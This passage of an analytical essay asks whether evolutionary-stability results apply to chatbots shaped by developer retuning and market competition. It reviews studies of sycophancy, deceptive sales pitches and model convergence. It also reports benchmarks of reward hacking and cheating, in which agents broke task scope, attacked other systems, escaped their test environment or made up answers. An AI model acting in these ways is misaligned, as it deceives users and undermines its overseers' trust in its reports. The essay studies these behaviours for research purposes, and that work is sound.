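In biology, k depends on how often mutations occur and how large they are. For a developer who tests small changes and keeps the ones that earn more, k would depend on how many changes the developer tries and how strongly it responds to the results. A larger k makes the trait change faster, but the trait still stops changing at the same point, where having slightly more or less of it no longer increases the payoff. This shared stopping point is the best reason to think that stability results could carry over to chatbots. If developers favour the same payoff-increasing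 changes that selection would, they may reach the same equilibrium sooner.

Heifetz and colleagues identify a class of games in which this is especially likely. In these games, one can repeatedly eliminate options that always do worse than some other option until only one remains. Any process that makes types with higher payoffs grow faster will then lead to the remaining type, as long as every type was present at the start. Retuning relaxes that last requirement, since a developer can create a type that nobody has tried. The example with two owners belongs to this class, but the negotiation game doesn't. But Heifetz and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't establish whether a population will ever reach the stable state.

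#### What a short test leaves out

Developers choose changes based on measurements that may leave out part of the payoff that selection would act on. In the example with α = 0.95, the owner gains 12 once the rival has responded, but a trial that ended before then would show a loss of 1, and the owner would abandon the idea. Owners who relied on such trials would go on rewarding only profit, whereas selection on total profit would favour the distortion.

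Cooperation has the same weakness. When a constant defector meets an unforgiving cooperator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it earns 5 points in the first round, while two cooperators playing each other would earn 3 each. After two rounds, the defector and each of the paired cooperators would have 6 points. After three, the defector would have 7 and the cooperators 9 each. A company that tested its agents on single encounters would therefore train them to defect, even if defectors would lose users over a year. A week-long A/B test like Meta's can measure whether people come back the next day, but may be too short for a reputation to suffer.

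#### Firms that behave "as if" they were maximising

Economists had a similar argument about firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian asked whether economists could explain markets without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. He imagined travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. An observer could predict which travellers would get far, even though none of them had planned well. Likewise, a market can favour suitable firms whatever their managers were thinking. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress that Alchian thought firms know too little to maximise profit, and that the market instead "adopts" the ones that fit.

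Milton Friedman used a stronger form of the argument in 1953. He argued that firms that fail to maximise their profits will lose out to more profitable rivals, so economists can treat the survivors as if they were maximising. Alchian set a lower standard, writing that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?*, 2023). Suppose that a chatbot would earn the most if it flattered users 40 per cent of the time but would make some profit at any rate between 5 and 60 per cent. We should expect a rate near 40 per cent if Friedman is right, but only a rate somewhere in the profitable range if Alchian is. A company whose investors tolerate losses could survive even outside that range.

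Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that Alchian hadn't explained how firms keep and copy successful behaviour. A firm that succeeds by accident may do something different next year, and its rivals may imitate the wrong part of what it did. Winter also thought that weak competition would exert little selective pressure. Developers can preserve a successful chatbot exactly, so keeping successful behaviour is less of a problem for them. But they can still copy the wrong thing, as when a company imitates a rival's cheerful tone although the rival grew because of its low price.

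Edith Penrose made a more basic criticism in 1952. She argued that treating a firm's innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained, while they are easy to understand as people's deliberate attempts to do something. Firms also try to change their environment to suit themselves, rather than only adapting to it. Levallois, who studied the history of Penrose's criticism, suggests that such debates involved social and cultural values as well as analytical questions.

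Penrose's objection applies strongly to the assumption that the game stays fixed. An AI company can make a deal to become the default assistant on a phone, or add a memory feature that makes leaving harder. If either makes users less likely to leave, the company can lower or raise its chatbot's rate of flattery without losing as many of them. The company has then deliberately changed the payoffs that determined the old equilibrium.

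Her point about explanation is harder to apply to traits that nobody intended. OpenAI's engineers wanted to bring users back, which explains why they compared versions by return rates. But the flattering version won because users returned to it more often, which is Alchian's kind of explanation. A useful account of retuning therefore needs both the developers' aims and the effects they failed to foresee.

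### A model of retuning against selection

A simple model shows how retuning and selection combine when they push in opposite directions. All its figures are invented. Suppose that users gradually move to more flattering chatbots, which adds 1 percentage point to average flattery each quarter. Developers want a lower rate, and each quarter they close some fraction of the gap between the current rate and their target. If x is the rate of flattery at the start of a quarter, T is the target and r is the fraction of the gap that developers close, then the rate at the start of the next quarter is:

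x + 1 − r × (x − T)

Flattery stops changing when the developers remove exactly as much as selection adds. That happens at:

x = T + 1/r

| | Target | Part of the gap closed each quarter | Flattery settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong control, independent target | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Weak control, independent target | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Strong control, market-driven target | 34% | 50% | 36% |

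In the first row, flattery in the population falls from 20 per cent to 16, 14, 13 and 12.5 per cent, and approaches 12. Selection continues throughout, but it keeps flattery only 2 points above the target. A prediction based on what users prefer would be badly wrong.

In the second row, the developers have the same aim but pursue it weakly, perhaps because they care more about other traits or cannot measure flattery well. Flattery has to rise 20 points above the target before their small corrections balance the push from users. Reaching that balance also takes much longer. A population that starts at 12 per cent needs more than three years to cover half of the distance to 30 per cent.

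The third row has strong control again but a different target. Suppose that 40 per cent is the rate at which chatbots would attract the most users, and that developers give this market optimum a weight of 80 per cent and their own preference for 10 per cent a weight of 20:

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 per cent

Flattery settles at 36 per cent, close to what the market rewards. Developers still make deliberate changes every quarter and control their chatbots as well as in the first row, but their target comes from a different source. This is a numerical version of Hendrycks' argument about breeders with little real choice. A forecast can't rely on the amount of retuning alone, because strong retuning can either make market pressure almost irrelevant or produce nearly everything the market rewards.

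The Price equation would not distinguish these cases either, because once flattery has settled, the selection term is +1 and the transmission term is −1 in every row. An observer would need to know the developers' target or see what happened when the market optimum changed. If the optimum fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the target in the third row would fall from 34 to 18, while the targets in the first two would stay at 10.

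A constant push from selection is unrealistic over a wide range. If developers closed only 2 per cent of the gap each quarter, the formula would put flattery at 60 per cent, well above the rate that users like best. Suppose instead that selection closes 5 per cent of the gap between current flattery and the market optimum of 40. The resting point becomes a weighted average of the optimum and the developers' target:

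(0.05 × 40 + r × T) / (0.05 + r)

The populations in the three rows then settle at about 12.7, 25 and 34.5 per cent. The weakly controlled population ends up exactly halfway between what developers want and what the market rewards, because the two forces are equally strong. The basic lesson is the same under both assumptions, but the level of flattery under weak control depends a good deal on how selection weakens near the optimum.

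Neither version includes rivals' reactions. If one company raised its target whenever another's chatbot became more flattering, T would change, and the developers would be playing a game like the one between the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model.

### Change that never settles

Fast retuning usually brings the population to its resting point sooner, but it can also prevent it from getting there. Suppose that developers try to close the entire gap to 10 per cent each quarter, but their measurements are one quarter old. Flattery starts at 20 per cent in two successive quarters, and selection still adds 1 point a quarter. The rate then goes through this sequence:

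20, 20, 11, 2, 2, 11, 20, 20, …

The developers see a flattery rate of 20 per cent and cut it by 10 points, but the figure is out of date, so they keep cutting after the rate has reached 11 per cent. When they see that their chatbots have become too blunt, they overcorrect again. The rate averages 11 per cent over the cycle but never stays there. A weaker response can give better control when information arrives late. If the developers closed only half the gap each time, the swings would die out and flattery would settle at 12 per cent.

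ChatGPT's swings between too flattering and too cold in 2025 look a little like a cycle, but two reversals are too few to establish one.

Competition can also cause cycles when no single strategy is best. In rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses, the mix of moves cycles forever under replicator dynamics. If players instead switch gradually to the best response, the population spirals in towards an even mixture of the three moves. Both processes follow the same payoffs and have the same resting point, but only the second converges to it. Developers who follow payoffs therefore need not end up where selection would.

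A population can also fail to settle because the resting point moves. In the model with a constant push from selection, if changing tastes raise the developers' target by 2 points every quarter, developers who close half the gap each quarter will eventually trail the target by 2 points after each adjustment, and those who close 5 per cent of it will trail by 38. In biology, environments often change slowly compared with the generations that adapt to them. For chatbots, a new feature or competitor can change the payoffs between one release and the next.

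### When stability results carry over

Whether a result about evolutionary stability applies to retuned chatbots depends on several conditions, which can hold for one disposition and not for another.

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The result carries over | Developers move towards the payoffs that selection would reward, their measurements include delayed effects and rivals' responses, the game has a single equilibrium that both processes reach, and the game changes more slowly than chatbots do |
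| It carries over in altered form | Developers also have aims of their own, so that the resting point shifts; or their changes lean in one direction, which decides between several stable strategies |
| It fails | Developers follow a metric that parts company with long-run success, one release can move the population past a tipping point, corrections overshoot, or the game changes too quickly |

The conditions of the original argument might still not hold if AI systems chose the changes instead of developers. Boudry and Friederich think that advanced AI systems that improve themselves may plan their own development, in which case variation would still be directed and selection would still involve foresight. The target in the model would then be the AI system's instead of its developer's.

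For cooperation among AI agents, the condition about measurements is probably the hardest in the first row to meet, because dishonesty often benefits an agent before it damages the agent's reputation. Developers who anticipated that damage could make their agents honest before any dishonest lineage lost its users.

Retuning can also maintain strategies that would not survive by themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, unconditional cooperators earn 15 points while a rare defector earns 25. If each strategy's number of successors is proportional to its points, the defectors' share initially grows by two-thirds in each generation. Developers could still keep defectors rare by finding more than 40 per cent of them in each generation and retraining those to cooperate. If the developers stopped, cooperation would start to decline.

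## Whether competition is making chatbots alike

If the evolutionary-stability argument is right, competition should lead AI lineages with different origins to similar, cooperative values. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Models from different companies increasingly express similar preferences and ideas, but some cheat at their work far more often than others. It is also unclear whether competition caused the similarities.

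### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when language models learn to win customers, votes and attention. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message.

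El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for deception and other harms. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the second kind of training.

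| | Qwen | Llama | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | 3.7 → 4.9 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 | 6.1 → 0.7 |

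The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the task. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them 520 times out of 925. Nine of the ten rates in the table rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description it was given didn't mention silicone.

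Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because the two figures come from different training runs. Under the first method, Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 percentage points and its rate of misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise came from the second method. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent under the first method, although the model won almost no extra customers. Some of the deception may therefore have been a side effect of training rather than the reason messages won. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help to distinguish between these explanations.

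This was retuning for a competitive payoff. The audience selected messages, but both lineages survived and neither took users from the other. If lineages are the units in the Price equation, all of the change falls under the transmission term.

The same pressure also didn't reliably make the two models more alike. Their rates of disinformation in posts became much closer because Qwen's rose and Llama's fell, but the gap in populism widened under both training methods. The other gaps were small from the start.

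### Whether capable models have similar preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how strongly each model favoured each outcome. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge had preferences more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on overlapping text.

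Noise could explain part of the trend. Mazeika and colleagues also found that less capable models choose less consistently, which makes their preferences harder to measure. Random errors weaken a correlation in a predictable way:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Models could appear to converge just because their answers became more consistent. The measured correlation between two models' preferences depends on reliability, which is how well repeated measurements of the same model agree. If the true correlation is 0.8, the measured correlation will be 0.4 when both reliabilities are 0.5, and 0.72 when both are 0.9.

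Later studies confirmed that models' choices are consistent, but their findings differ on how much this matters. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing, but these preferences didn't affect the quality of the models' work. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same choices into different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The order of preferences stayed broadly the same, but the models' trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Two models that agree in a bare questionnaire may therefore disagree when people use them for real work.

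In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose tasks and then do them. The models ranked question types similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. They agreed less when ranking industries for professional work, where correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 and a few pairs of models didn't agree at all. Models tended to agree with others of similar capability. Noise alone wouldn't produce that pattern, because it would make a weak model agree more with a strong model than with another weak one. Capability therefore seems to change which tasks models prefer, as well as how consistently they choose.

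All 20 models preferred to avoid questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It shows that models can converge on bad dispositions as well as good ones.

Models also disagree on some moral questions. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested how willing they were to endorse utilitarian actions, which aim at the best overall result, in 32 personal dilemmas. Google's Gemma 3 endorsed such actions significantly more than GPT-4.1 did, and QwQ endorsed them most.

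### Similar ideas in different words

Researchers often compare answers by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how similar the lists are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to open-ended requests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they contain different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas still passed the original study's convergence threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of their similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and about 80 per cent of the answers compared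 it to a river, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

They also criticised the original study for having no human baseline. Two other sources provide one. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that answers from different model families resembled each other more than different people's answers did, in almost every language tested. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found the same on standard creativity tests, even after allowing for differences in how people and models structure their answers.

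Chatbots from different providers seem to be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models had to invent unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where zero is identical. For a wider range of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

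In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) also found that newer models from different families were closer together. However, many of their 10,000 prompts came from tests with correct answers, so models would become more alike just by making fewer mistakes. Also, 21 of the 32 models were still closest to a model from their own family.

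The trend also depends on what researchers measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed five families of open models with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between families' embeddings fell by 10 per cent, but it rose by 9.6 per cent when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence. The second method agreed better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed the families growing apart, including measures of vocabulary and of how answers ended. But each model's own answers generally became more repetitive.

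### Large differences in cheating

Models differ much more in how honestly they carry out tasks. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios that test AI agents for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

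CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also found large differences, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two tests count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Company | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% |
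| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Gemini, 75% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7, 50.9% | Grok, 78% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results in Gray Swan's test of cheating, but in another safety test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

The differences can be much smaller in other tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a cybersecurity task or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 11.4 to 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models still cheated in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that the GPT-5 models mostly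 attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. AISI concluded that cheating does not depend on capability alone, because training techniques also affect it substantially.

Competing chatbots can also show different kinds of honesty by handling uncertainty very differently. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were competing for many of the same customers, tested each other's models in 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that two Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of uncertain questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made up more information.

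Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that models often learn to cheat in training, when they get rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. Customers may not notice this cheating, and if they don't, developers would face little market pressure to remove it. Differences in how chatbots cheat are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that chatbots have already become alike than against the theory that visible dishonesty eventually loses customers.

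### What could explain the similarities

At least six processes could make chatbots more alike, and only the last is differential survival.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | Models are already alike before post-training | Models trained on separate texts stay different even after identical post-training |
| Training on another model's outputs | A model resembles one particular rival, down to its odd mistakes | The resemblance begins after the rival's release and disappears if developers leave out its outputs |
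| Imitation of rivals | Popular traits spread after a delay | Traits that rivals can observe spread, while equally useful hidden ones don't |
| Common metrics | Models become alike in whatever the metric rewards | Developers with no contact converge if they use the same metric, and diverge if one of them changes it |
| Law and public pressure | Many developers change the same trait after a new rule or scandal | One company's chatbots behave differently in countries with different rules |
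| Differential survival | Unusual lineages lose users or die out | Conversations become more alike even though no surviving lineage changes |

Suppose, as an invented example of the last row, that three chatbots cheat 5, 10 and 60 per cent of the time and have 40, 40 and 20 per cent of users respectively. The chatbots of two randomly chosen users differ in cheating rate by 18.4 percentage points on average. If most users of the worst chatbot leave, so that the shares become 49, 49 and 2 per cent, the average difference falls to 4.5 points. A researcher who compared the three chatbots without weighting them by their share of users would find no change.

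Differential survival can't explain the 10 per cent fall in distance that Qiu and colleagues found. All five families had a release in every year and counted equally, so neither departures nor users' choices could affect the average, and the families themselves must have changed. Patel and colleagues also gave each provider equal weight within a period, so users switching between providers couldn't have affected their result. But different providers appear in different periods, so the arrival or departure of unusual ones could have contributed to the trend they found.

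Shared training text probably isn't the whole explanation either. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, at successive stages of post-training. The distance between their answers' embeddings, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning, was 0.252 after both had learned from example conversations. It fell to 0.172 after training on which answers people or other models preferred, and to 0.164 after a last stage that rewarded checkable results. Post-training made the models' answers more alike in meaning, although it made some of their habits, such as their opening phrases, more different. Because both series come from the same institute, this may be weak evidence about companies that keep their methods secret.

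The effect of training on rivals' outputs is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this effect or that of shared data and techniques. Developers could test for the effect of rivals' outputs by training two otherwise identical models, one with a rival's answers and one without. Outsiders could look for unusual errors that appear in one company's model and then in another's. Shared correct answers would be much weaker evidence, since both models might have learned them independently.

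El and Zou's experiment comes closest to a test of common metrics, because two models with different origins learned from the same simulated audience. Its mixed results suggest that a shared metric doesn't guarantee convergence, at least over one round of training. Gray Swan's tracker could provide a larger test. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top" on safety. If developers whose models have high cheating rates retrain them soon after publication, before losing many customers, public pressure or a common metric would explain the change better than differential survival. It would still matter whether the models became more honest or only learned to do well on the test.

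### From similar behaviour to stable values

Two agents could behave identically and still have different values. One might avoid cheating because it values honesty and the other because it expects someone to check. Researchers could try to tell them apart by varying the chance of detection and the benefits of cheating. If their behaviour diverges when cheating becomes safe, the earlier match came from their circumstances. Wang and colleagues cite research in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. Questionnaires alone may therefore overstate how far values have converged.

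Showing that a similarity between models is stable requires evidence over time. Patel and colleagues measured a falling distance between models, but this doesn't show where the distance will stop falling. Two lineages may also become alike briefly while moving in opposite directions, as Qwen and Llama did in their rates of disinformation in posts. If further training had continued in the same directions, their rates would have crossed and moved apart again.

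A better test would follow lineages after a disturbance. Suppose several companies' agents all cheat about 5 per cent of the time, and then a change in training raises one company's rate to 20 per cent. If that company's agents lose users to the others until cheating is rare again, selection is keeping the rate low. If the company instead reverses the change before any users leave, the low rate may be just as durable, but it depends on the company being able to notice the problem and willing to fix it.
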